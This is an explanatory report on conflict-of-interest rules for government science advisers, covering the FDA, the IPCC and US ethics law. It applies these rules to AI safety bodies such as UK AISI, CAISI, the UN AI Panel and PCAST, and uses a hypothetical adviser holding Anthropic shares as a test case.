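# Conflict-of-interest rules for government science advisers and their application to AI safety experts

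## What a conflict of interest is and why AI safety advice raises the question

Governments get much of their scientific advice from people who do not work for them full-time, such as university researchers, practising doctors, engineers and sometimes people who left a company in the industry a few months before. Conflict-of-interest rules cover the money, jobs and funding that tie these advisers to the industry they advise on. They set out who has to declare an interest, who reads the declaration, and what happens when the advice would affect the value of an adviser's own shares. Regulators of medicines and nuclear power have worked with such rules for decades, but the question is newer for artificial intelligence. Britain opened the first government institute for testing advanced AI models in late 2023 and hired some of its staff from the companies whose models it tests.

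### The parts of the definition

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) set out the idea for the medical profession, and a US Institute of Medicine committee drew on it in 2009 for the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one.

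The primary interest is whatever the person is there to serve. For a doctor that is the patient's welfare, and for a government adviser it is an honest and competent judgement on the question the government asked. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends or students. Most are legitimate. Rules concentrate on money, and the committee thought this reasonable because money is easier to count and compare, which makes a rule about it easier to apply fairly, not because money corrupts people more than ambition does.

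A conflict of interest is a risk of biased advice, and it exists whether or not the advice turns out to be biased. An adviser who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if their advice about its drug is scrupulously fair.

People sometimes take offence at this. A common reply is that they would never let money influence them. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Others ask for their advice to be judged on its merits, whatever they own. But many of the people who depend on expert advice can't judge it, and those who can may only do so after the damage is done. People who make this second reply also overlook public confidence, which the committee counted as the second purpose of these rules, alongside the integrity of the judgement.

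Whether rules should also cover the mere appearance of a conflict is still disputed. The committee disliked treating apparent conflicts as a separate category. It reasoned that every conflict is already judged by how things look to someone who cannot know the adviser's motives, and that a loose rule about appearances allows uninformed suspicion to be treated as a charge. Most scientific bodies do cover appearances, judging by the survey in *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), a background paper for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Health Organization, for example, considers how an adviser's interests would look to a reasonable member of the public. US ethics rules have a separate permission, the appearance authorization, for officials who have no financial conflict in law but whose impartiality someone could reasonably question. A strong opinion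 from which the adviser gains nothing is classed as bias instead, and scientific bodies usually handle it by balancing the panel.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee proposed judging by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the interest is worth more, the relationship is longer or closer, or the person has more discretion. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent checks the work.

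### Four remedies and one criminal law

Four terms cover most of what an appointing body can do about a conflict:

- Disclosure means telling the appointing body about an interest; public disclosure means that outsiders can read it too.
- Recusal means stepping aside from a discussion or decision that touches the interest.
- Divestment means selling the interest or giving it up.
- A waiver is a formal decision that a person may take part in spite of a financial conflict.

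Disclosure comes first, since nobody can address an interest they don't know about. In the US executive branch, an ethics official reviews the filing and can negotiate a remedy with the filer if there is a conflict, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* explains. Neither disclosure alone nor a waiver removes the conflict, but a waiver means that someone in authority has accepted the risk. Under the guidance in *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, from the US Office of Government Ethics, agencies generally consider an individual waiver only when no standing exemption solves the problem and neither recusal nor divestment is reasonable.

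Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute, forbids executive-branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The prohibition also covers special government employees, a category of part-time or temporary staff that includes many outside advisers. Officials must also stay out of matters in which they know that a spouse, minor child, business partner, current employer, or anyone with whom they are negotiating a future job has a financial interest, but the statute does not list former employers.

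### Three established systems and three AI bodies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the country, and for difficult cases it convenes advisory committees of outside specialists. The committees discuss the evidence and usually vote, and then the agency decides. Specialists in a disease have often run trials or consulted for the companies that sell drugs for it, so the FDA checks members' finances against the agenda before each meeting. Most voting members are special government employees, so Section 208 applies to them.

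The IPCC assesses climate science for governments and relies largely on volunteers. It had no panel-wide conflict policy until the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed its procedures and recommended one. The IPCC task group that took up the recommendation tried to protect the reports' credibility without burdening unpaid scientists so much that they stayed away.

Nuclear regulators rely more on fixed bans. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids many of its staff to own shares in companies on a list it draws up, so nobody has to estimate how much a particular engineer's holding might sway a particular decision. But the ban also applies to staff whose holdings would never have affected a decision.

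The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is part of a government department. It tests leading AI models before their release and tells policymakers what the models can do. It reports an annual budget of £66 million and a technical staff of more than 100.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is far smaller, with $10 million a year in funding. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

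The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) is closer in design to the IPCC. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, after an open call that drew over 2,600 applications, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so after appointment. It also allows no more than two members with the same affiliation.

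UK AISI and CAISI consist mostly of full-time staff, whereas an FDA committee member may attend a few meetings a year. Conflicts of interest raise the same concern for both groups, because both advise a government about a company's product.

### Three verdicts

Comparing an AI body with the older systems can lead to one of three verdicts on each norm.

"Norm observed" means that public evidence shows the body, or someone in it, following the practice. For example, Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that he sold the stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. This shows that one person divested, but not whether a rule required it or whether the institute would ask the same of a junior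 researcher.

"Norm missing" means that the public record shows that the practice is absent. The UN AI Panel's preliminary report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report gave no amounts, no conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture. Outsiders can check what a report publishes, so we can say with confidence that itemised disclosure was missing from this one.

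Most other practices happen in private, so the finding for them will often be "not publicly known". The AI Security Institute's public description of itself lists its leaders' former employers but does not mention conflict rules. This is only weak evidence that it has none, because few organisations put their rules on share ownership in an introductory page, and civil servants have general conduct rules anyway. However, a rule that nobody outside can see does little for public confidence, even if it works well.

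The UN Panel's recusal rules are a similar case. The resolution requires disclosure but has no provision on recusal, and it did not specify how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes that omission to governments' failure to agree on more. The Panel may have since settled the matter internally.

### Why AI is a hard case

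Much of the relevant expertise was developed inside a few companies. UK AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department wanted a new director for CAISI in spring 2026, it first picked Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, then chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. The episode shows a government turning to these companies for someone who understands frontier models, the most capable ones, but it is not evidence about conflict rules one way or the other.

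Drug regulators have a similar problem, but they can turn to teaching hospitals and universities that run their own clinical trials. Few people outside the AI companies have trained a frontier model, so a government that appointed only people with no ties to those companies would give up a good deal of knowledge.

AI companies often give researchers a large part of their pay as lab equity, meaning shares, options or similar claims on the value of a company that develops frontier models. Researchers can hold this equity for years after they leave the job, and its value can grow enormously. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported in 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. The Institute of Medicine committee had singled out equity in small biotechnology companies for a similar reason, since one trial result can multiply its value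 or wipe it out.

People inside the industry know that a financial stake in an AI company can look like a conflict of interest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in 2026, two months before any equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon presumably said this because listeners might discount a warning from someone with shares.

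Researchers who work outside both companies and governments often depend on philanthropy, and a few donors, some of whom made their money in technology, pay for much of that work. The same donor can therefore support both an expert body and the outlet that publishes criticism of it. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism of the Panel by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath the article that it had received a grant from the Omidyar Network, whose fund was one of the Panel's named donors. The tie evidently did not stop publication, but a reader needed the disclosure to notice it.

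Conflicts of interest in AI safety advice look even more serious under the committee's severity test. The committee held that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, but methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled, so testers have wide discretion. Independent checking is also limited, because UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private, some of it for understandable security reasons, and CAISI has stopped publishing.

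### Adviser A

This report uses an invented adviser to test the rules. Adviser A left Anthropic eight months ago and still holds 2,000 of its shares. At the November public offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), the holding is worth $166,000. A now draws a salary from a nonprofit that gets 60% of its budget from one foundation, whose main donor holds lab equity.

The shares are the simplest of these ties. The committee suggested measuring a financial interest against typical income in the profession. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. A's holding is worth roughly 85% of that, which is a large amount to have invested in one company.

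The old job no longer pays A anything, but A left only eight months ago, presumably still has friends at the company, and might want to go back. The salary is the hardest tie to assess. A has no direct stake in the donor's shares, but A's employer would struggle without the foundation's money, and the foundation depends on someone who gets richer when AI companies do well. It isn't obvious which way this would bias A's advice, because a donor who pays for safety research may well want stricter rules despite owning the shares.

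Suppose the US government made A a special government employee and asked for advice on whether an Anthropic model was safe to release. Section 208 would cover the shares, so A would need to step aside, sell them or get a waiver. The nonprofit's finances would also count because it is A's current employer, but the statute does not list an employer's funders, those funders' donors or the company A left. Whether A would be a special government employee at all depends on how the government made the appointment.

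## Deciding which advisers the rules cover

Adviser A could advise the US government in four capacities, and A's 2,000 Anthropic shares would matter differently in each. An ethics official has to establish A's legal status before looking at the shares, because it determines whether Section 208 applies and which form, if any, A has to fill in.

### Four capacities

| Capacity | What A would file | What A could do while keeping the shares |
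|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | A public report in a senior post, a confidential one in many others | Work on matters that don't affect Anthropic's value, or on others with a waiver |
| Special government employee | Usually a confidential report | The same, but an extra kind of waiver exists for committee members |
| Representative member | No federal ethics form, though the agency may ask its own questions | Speak, and on some committees vote, for the group A represents |
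| Informal consultant | Nothing | Give an opinion when an official asks for one |

CAISI's full-time staff are presumably regular employees. Federal law bars outsiders from paying regular employees for their government work, so the nonprofit couldn't keep paying A's salary while A tested models for the Commerce Department.

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that agencies could use outside experts for part of the year without making them give up their careers. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the limit on their service at 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. As a special government employee, A could keep the nonprofit salary.

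The number of days an adviser works can be disputed. David Sacks, who kept some AI investments under waivers, was a special government employee while serving as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In September 2025, Democrats in Congress asked whether he had worked more than 130 days, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. But agencies estimate the days in advance, and someone who exceeds an honest estimate doesn't automatically become a regular employee.

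Representative members are exempt because an agency appoints them to argue for a group, such as chipmakers or patients, so nobody relies on them for a neutral judgement that their shares could distort. Archived guidance from the US Office of Government Ethics, *Advisory Committee Members*, confirms that executive-branch ethics rules don't apply to representatives or to independent contractors who sit on committees.

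A could properly be a representative only if A spoke for a group, such as AI safety nonprofits. If the agency wanted A's own judgement, it should make A a special government employee. But where the law behind a committee doesn't set its members' status, agency officials decide, and they may want to avoid the paperwork or keep a particular expert. In 2004 the GAO found that several departments had classed people as representatives even though they wanted them for their own expertise, so those people were not screened for conflicts.

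Informal consultants are the hardest group to classify. After press coverage of the issue, the Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* (2018) examined how far ethics law applies to the people around a president, who has wide freedom to choose advisers. In a 1977 opinion, Justice Department lawyers had concluded that an unnamed friend of President Carter did not become a government employee by discussing policy with him, even often, but did by calling and chairing meetings of agency staff. By that test, A could take a phone call about a new model and stay outside the rules, but the rules would apply if A ran the government's evaluation of it.

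### The committee has a status too

With some exceptions, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates any group that includes outsiders and that the President or an agency sets up or uses to get its collective advice. The group needs a charter, and its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented. The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, let the public attend, and keep minutes.

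Agencies can close all or part of a meeting on certain grounds, such as classified material. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, gave notice that the committee advising it on its policies, organisation and budget would hold a partly closed meeting in June 2026 (NIST, 2026).

The Act has no formula for balance, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement. Balancing opinions also does little about conflicts of interest. A committee split evenly between shareholders of Nvidia and shareholders of its rival AMD might look balanced, but every member would gain from a boom in AI chips.

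The rules under the Act require agency heads to have members' interests reviewed, but only against the ethics laws that apply to those members, and hardly any apply to representatives. A representative can therefore take part in a fully public meeting without declaring any shares, while a special government employee on a panel outside the Act may be thoroughly screened and then give advice in private.

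### Outside the rules at the FDA

Both gaps exist at the FDA. The agency has two committees that review opioids, each with 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative. Each committee may also have one non-voting industry representative, and the conflict rules for voting members don't cover that person.

This arrangement is sensible in some ways. The industry member can explain how companies run trials or make a drug, everyone present knows that the member represents industry, and the member does not vote. But what the member says in the discussion may still change how others vote. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, citing low public trust, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed. However, as the GAO points out, Congress requires the committees that advise on approving new drugs to include someone from the drug industry,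 though not someone whom the matter under discussion directly affects.

In the same year the FDA convened five "expert panels". Its website describes them as roundtables of independent scientists who review evidence and recommend regulatory action, which sounds a lot like what an advisory committee does. FDA officials told the GAO that the panels differ from advisory committees and that the Act doesn't apply to them. The GAO left the panels out of its audit and didn't explain the agency's legal reasoning. One possible ground is an exception in the federal rules for groups whose members give individual opinions rather than collective advice.

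If the FDA is right, it can choose whether to balance a panel or publish minutes. Section 208 would still bind a panellist whom the agency had appointed as a special government employee, but it might not bind a professor who had only accepted an invitation to speak. An agency can therefore take industry representatives off its committees for the sake of public trust and still get advice through panels with fewer safeguards, though this doesn't show that the panellists had conflicts.

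### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise the President and Congress. Members of Congress chose most of the 15 commissioners, who included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission until it closed in 2021.

The founding statute treated the commissioners as federal employees, so ethics law covered them. People who serve part-time normally file confidential reports, which federal rules require agencies to withhold from the public. Eamon Javers reported for CNBC in 2022 that Schmidt and connected entities had made more than 50 investments in AI companies during the chairmanship, and that information about the investments wasn't public. Javers found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rules, and a spokesperson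 said Schmidt had followed them all.

An adviser can have a serious conflict of interest without breaking any rule. The commission recommended doubling federal funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, as Members of Congress (2026) recalled in a letter to the White House. An investor in dozens of AI companies could expect to gain from that. But Section 208 applies only to a "particular" matter, and the ethics regulations exclude broad policy choices that affect a large and varied group of people. That exclusion probably covers a recommendation to fund a whole field of research, though it would not cover a recommendation to give one company a contract.

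The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued the commission in September 2019 to get its records and open its meetings. That December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. In June 2020 he rejected the government's argument that an agency couldn't also be an advisory committee, and held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied as well.

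The commission delivered its final report nine months later, so it had done much of its work by the time the court settled the public's right to attend its meetings. It followed the norm of open meetings late and under a court order. The chair's AI investments were not publicly disclosed, and EPIC's victory didn't change that, because neither law makes confidential financial reports public.

### The Homeland Security board

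The Department of Homeland Security announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The board was to advise on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, alongside civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

Such a board is useful partly because a power company can't judge a model's risks without help from the people who built it, and because chief executives, unlike outside experts, can commit their companies to change. The potential for conflicts of interest became visible in November 2024, when the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out the responsibilities of AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. Several board members ran companies that would have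 had to pay for stricter requirements.

In his executive order on AI, President Biden had directed the department to set up the board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. That section lets the Secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if the Secretary publishes the committee's purpose and membership. The public was therefore entitled to know who sat on the board, but not necessarily to observe its meetings.

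Section 871 also extends the special waiver for committee members to special government employees on exempted committees, so Congress evidently expected some members to have that status, though it didn't require it. Neither the order nor the statute specifies whether Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, sat as a special government employee or as a representative. A special government employee in his position would have had to file a financial report and might have needed a waiver to advise on the duties of AI developers, while a representative would have needed neither. The board had little time to test the arrangement before the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

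### The President's Council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has advised successive presidents and has often included people from industry. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, was on President Biden's council, as were senior scientists from Nvidia and Microsoft. Many of the other members were academics, judging by the list of 28 in PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024).

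President Trump appointed 13 members to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in March 2026, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, is a university scientist, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). On the council in Trump's first term, eight of 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, up to a total of 24, so the proportions could change.

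Some members who seem to come from outside AI also have a stake in it. R&D World (2026) reviewed their business interests and found seven current or former technology chiefs or founders whose companies' revenues depend directly on AI growth, and two investors in AI companies. Another two run energy start-ups that benefit from data centres' demand for electricity. One of them, Jacob DeWitte, leads the nuclear company Oklo, which has a 1.2-gigawatt deal with Zuckerberg's Meta.

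These stakes matter more now that the council has taken on AI risk. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force agreed on October 15 to commission a report on AI risk from the council. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Meta and Google develop advanced models, so Zuckerberg and Brin would be advising on how far the government should hold their own companies to account.

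The legal requirements for the council's members depend on their status. The White House order that re-established the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), doesn't state that status. It calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government", which could describe either kind of member. The lack of pay doesn't settle the question, because special government employees can be unpaid. Nor does the word "representatives", which can simply mean people drawn from a sector.

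If the members are special government employees, their financial reports would normally be confidential, and Section 208 would apply to only some of their work on the risk report. A general discussion of AI risk is probably too broad to count as a particular matter. A proposal to license frontier models probably would count, because it would affect a handful of companies. A standing exemption in the ethics regulations lets committee members advise on industry-wide matters despite an interest that comes from their outside job, but it doesn't cover shares. Zuckerberg could therefore rely on it for his job at Meta but would still need a waiver for his stock.

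The two main grounds for such a waiver are that the interest is too small to affect the member's integrity, or that the government's need for the member outweighs the conflict. The first would be hard to argue for Zuckerberg, whose wealth R&D World put at $191 billion, presumably most of it in Meta shares. Agencies generally have to make waivers available to the public, so outsiders could request them, but there would be none to request if the members are representatives. In that case, Adviser A, a special government employee with $166,000 in Anthropic shares, could face stricter rules than Zuckerberg when advising on the same proposal.

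Public access to the council's work is less certain than it used to be. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) announced a livestreamed meeting and noted that the Federal Advisory Committee Act required public notice. Trump's order assigns duties under the Act only "insofar as" it may apply to the council, though earlier presidents' orders used much the same wording. In February 2026, before the appointments, the members of Congress who wrote to the White House complained that they could find no recent public record of the council's membership or progress. The White House published the appointees' names the following month.

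The order's case for seating industry leaders is that the country needs its best minds from business as well as from universities and government. A better argument is that people who run AI and chip companies know what the next generation of systems will be able to do and what a safety measure would cost, often well before outsiders do. Their interests are also obvious, so people will read Huang's advice with Nvidia in mind.

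The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate power in government, objects in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) that the council lets executives lobby the President without lobbyists. It also claims that the members lack technical expertise, which is wrong about Martinis, a Nobel laureate, and about Su and Huang, who trained as electrical engineers. The lobbying objection is harder to dismiss, because nearly all the members have a stake in the industry. Readers can discount one executive's opinion when other members with nothing to gain are there to contradict it, but this council has few such members, and its reports would still carry the authority of a scientific body.

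The FDA gives industry one nonvoting seat alongside 11 voting members. Under a similar arrangement, a risk report would have authors without AI holdings, and Huang and Zuckerberg could still point out their errors. Finding such authors would be difficult for the part on controlling AI models, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. It would be much easier for biosecurity and critical infrastructure, where universities and national laboratories have plenty of specialists who own no part of an AI company.

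## Declaring interests at the IPCC and at the AI panels

Once an appointing body knows whom its rules cover, it has to find out what those people own and who pays them. The IPCC is the closest model for the UN AI Panel. No criminal law like Section 208 backs the IPCC's rules, and the main sanction is to bar people who don't comply from taking part.

### How the IPCC got its policy

The IPCC published four major assessments before it had a panel-wide conflict-of-interest policy. After the press reported errors in the fourth, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council in 2010 for an independent review. The Council recommended a "rigorous" policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports, from the chair to the technical staff. Two other large international reviews, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and the Global Biodiversity Assessment, also had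 no conflict policy for their authors.

The IPCC divides its assessments among three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts, and ways to limit climate change. Two of them wrote interim rules while the panel was still negotiating its own, and the IPCC's 2011 background paper describes both sets. Working Group I gave examples of conflicts, such as an author who sits on the board of an advocacy group or issues a press release that prejudges the assessment. It left financial conflicts for the panel to settle. Working Group II covered strong opinions as well as conflicts. Because its leaders worried about confidentiality, authors disclosed their interests in a private conversation instead of on a form.

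An early draft of the panel-wide policy included voluntary disclosure as an option. Most of the governments that commented preferred a mandatory policy, as did all the commenters from the Bureau, the IPCC's elected leadership. The panel adopted the policy in May 2011, and the procedures and disclosure form that November. It has amended them three times, in 2014, 2016 and August 2024, mostly by changing the form.

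### Conflict and bias

The current version of the IPCC (2011) policy covers the Bureau, the lead authors responsible for each chapter's content, the review editors, and the professional staff who support the working groups. Contributing authors don't have to declare anything, because they supply material without a decisive say in the drafting.

Under the IPCC's policy, someone has a conflict of interest if they could secure "a direct and material gain" through a report's conclusions. A strong opinion alone counts as bias, which the people who choose the authors are supposed to balance. An engineer who believes the world can't do without carbon capture has a bias, so the IPCC would want a sceptic on the same team. If the engineer also owned a patent on capture equipment, they would have a conflict of interest too, and adding a sceptic wouldn't remove it.

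This distinction is sensible, since a panel that excluded everyone with firm opinions would lose many of the people who know the subject best. But the policy doesn't define a conflict consistently. One paragraph defines it as any current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give anyone an unfair advantage. The next paragraph uses the narrower test of direct and material gain. An unpaid seat on the board of a campaign group could meet the first definition but not the second. Under the policy, people should disclose such seats if they are significant and relevant, but not all of them are conflicts, so whoever reads the form has to decide which ones are.

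AI panels need the same distinction between bias and conflict of interest, because their members often disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A researcher convinced that frontier models could cause a catastrophe has a bias, and so does one convinced that the danger is hype. Adviser A's 2,000 Anthropic shares are a conflict of interest whatever A believes about the danger.

The IPCC's policy applies only to current interests, which include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying for a job later. It excludes past interests that have ended and "cannot reasonably affect current behavior", so it is debatable whether a job that someone left recently counts. The World Health Organization (WHO) avoided that problem by asking its experts for the past four years of employment and research support, according to the 2011 background paper. Under that rule, A would have to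 declare the old job at Anthropic.

### The questions on the form

The IPCC's original disclosure form had three yes-or-no questions, with space for details, about professional activities, financial interests, and anything else that could affect the person's objectivity. In the first batch of forms from candidates for the Bureau in 2015, most candidates answered "No" to all three questions and gave no details. The committee that reviewed the forms asked governments to encourage fuller answers, then wrote to the candidates directly. For some of the 87 candidates, it eventually read their CVs to judge whether "No" was plausible.

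A plain "No" can be honest, because a university climatologist with no investments or consulting work may have nothing to declare. But the reader can't tell that person from someone who gave the question little thought. The IPCC (2016) review of the policy acknowledged this problem and said the committee had been working from "very limited information".

The panel replaced the form in 2016 and revised it in 2024. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), which reports on environmental diplomacy, covered the full session where governments negotiated the 2024 revision. Saudi Arabia said that the changes were unnecessary and that the new section on employment mixed commercial appointments with other kinds. The United States objected to including "governmental or non-governmental" appointments there. The committee's representative offered to restore the original wording on these points, and the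 panel accepted an amended form. Governments nominate many IPCC authors and all Bureau candidates, so they were editing questions that their own nominees would have to answer.

The current form is much more specific than the first one. The table lists the current form's main questions, with AI in place of climate science, and the answers Adviser A would have to write.

| Subject of the question | A's answer |
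|---|---|
| Positions with other bodies in the field | Yes, the job at the nonprofit |
| Pay from an organisation with an interest in the subject | Yes, the nonprofit salary |
| Shares, options or business interests in a company with an interest in the subject | Yes, 2,000 Anthropic shares |
| Patents or proprietary knowledge in commercial use | Probably no, since A may know company secrets but doesn't own them |
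| Expert testimony for an organisation in a current legal or regulatory case | No |

Further questions cover research grants, unpaid board seats, paid public speaking, and the interests of people close to the author, such as adult children, siblings and close colleagues. Authors must name whoever pays for their IPCC travel. Under the guidance attached to the form, they must also disclose the relevant interests of "sponsoring or funding entities", so A would probably have to mention the foundation behind the nonprofit too.

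The form has no question about former employers. The IPCC does ask people to send a CV with it, so a reader would learn that A used to work at Anthropic, but A would not have to explain whether that job still matters.

The first form advised that financial interests under $10,000 would not usually be significant. The current form has no such figure, so authors can no longer use it as an easy excuse for leaving something out, but two authors with identical small holdings may reasonably give different answers. The UK's Royal Society used a threshold of £25,000 for shares in 2011, so the IPCC had a precedent for a more generous limit. A's $166,000 is far above both amounts.

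The form still relies on people to judge which interests are relevant. The strictest alternative the IPCC's task group found in 2011 was to make people list everything they own and let the reviewer decide what matters. Few organisations did this, and the group considered it invasive and a heavy burden on both sides. As a compromise, the WHO generally let its experts declare what they thought relevant, but required them to report everything connected with the tobacco industry over four years. An AI panel could copy this quite easily by asking for every tie to a short list of frontier AI companies and leaving the rest to members' judgement.

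### Who reads the answers

A candidate for the Bureau submits the form before the election, and a Conflict of Interest Committee reviews it. Before lead authors and review editors start work, the leaders of their working group check them for conflicts. The task group wanted this arrangement because professional habits differ between fields such as atmospheric physics and energy economics. The leaders refer hard cases to the committee, and an author who disagrees with the working group can ask the committee for a review.

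If the reviewers find a conflict, they look for a solution with the person concerned. An author might sell shares or stay out of the relevant discussions. A candidate for office who can't resolve a conflict cannot stand for election. The committee may make an exception for a conflicted author who would make a "unique contribution" if the IPCC can keep the conflict from harming the report. It then has to publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

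This exception resembles a US waiver, and the task group expected it to help people from business keep taking part. AI panels also need people from industry, so a similar exception would clearly be useful to them. But uniqueness is hard to establish. The US National Academy of Sciences could accept a conflicted expert if nobody else with comparable qualifications was available, but according to the IPCC's background paper, this may be impossible to prove for the entire world. A panel would hardly ever use the exception if it took the test literally, but a loose reading could let in anybody famous.

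The committee is the weakest part of the design, because most of the people who judge the senior officers' forms are senior officers themselves. In the spring of 2011 the task group proposed five outside members with expertise in conflicts of interest, chosen by the IPCC's two parent organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. The task group thought this would give the committee some independence. In November the panel instead appointed all the elected members of its Executive Committee, 13 people at the time, and two lawyers from the parent organisations.

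The arrangement caused trouble at the 2015 elections. Hoesung Lee, who was running for chair of the IPCC, stepped aside as the committee's chair. His deputy, who was also the IPCC's acting chair, took over the committee but then gave up that role too, so a third member was leading it just before the vote. On the advice of a small group of outside experts, the committee agreed that members should not review the forms of candidates they were running against. It encouraged, but did not require, members to sit out a review when their own government had nominated the candidate.

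The current procedures require committee members to recuse themselves from their own cases. They don't mention cases about rivals or compatriots, though the committee's separate working methods may. Appeals have a similar problem. Someone who disagrees with a decision can ask the Bureau to review it, but the committee's elected members all sit on the Bureau too.

One argument for using insiders is that they know which outside roles matter in climate science. They can also read the forms during meetings they already attend, and they have been willing to correct their colleagues. In 2013 the committee advised Bureau members to keep their IPCC role separate from any role in UN climate negotiations. It also suggested seating senior officers away from their national delegations when governments approve reports. In 2014 it told a co-chair not to negotiate on topics she handled for the IPCC, although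 it had found no conflict of interest.

All of these cases involved government roles, which colleagues can see. The committee cannot see an officer's share portfolio, so it relies almost entirely on what people declare to identify financial interests. An AI panel would have more trouble with this than the IPCC, because shares and options account for more of the conflicts of interest in AI.

### What outsiders can see

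The IPCC keeps completed forms confidential. It stores them for five years after the end of the assessment cycle in which the person took part, then destroys them. The only exception is the notice about a conflicted author whom the committee allows to stay. The WHO kept declarations for at least ten years, and the Royal Society let the public read declarations by appointment.

Confidentiality may make IPCC authors more candid. They are volunteers, and a scientist may be willing to tell a committee about a spouse's investments but not to make them public. However, outsiders must trust the committee's summary, which is very short. In March 2026 the committee reported that it had reviewed annual updates from 46 officers, along with reports from the working groups, and had identified no conflict of interest (IPCC, 2026). It did not say how many people had declared an interest, sold an investment,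 or agreed to stay out of a discussion.

The result could mean that the officers had no serious conflicts, that they had dealt with any beforehand, or that the committee sets a high bar for calling something a conflict. The published summary fits all three explanations. A few totals would help distinguish them without naming anyone.

Some of the IPCC's own leaders are unhappy with the process. In comments that the IPCC (2026) secretariat compiled for the panel's March session, Bureau members Diana Ürge-Vorsatz and Oliver Geden called it opaque and asked for clarity about what happens after a form reveals a possible conflict. Sonia Seneviratne and Ürge-Vorsatz said that practices differ so much between working groups that people are treated unequally. This is a drawback of letting each group judge its own authors. Seneviratne suggested letting the committee handle cases that cut across the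 groups. These criticisms are more convincing from insiders who have seen the forms than they would be from an outside critic.

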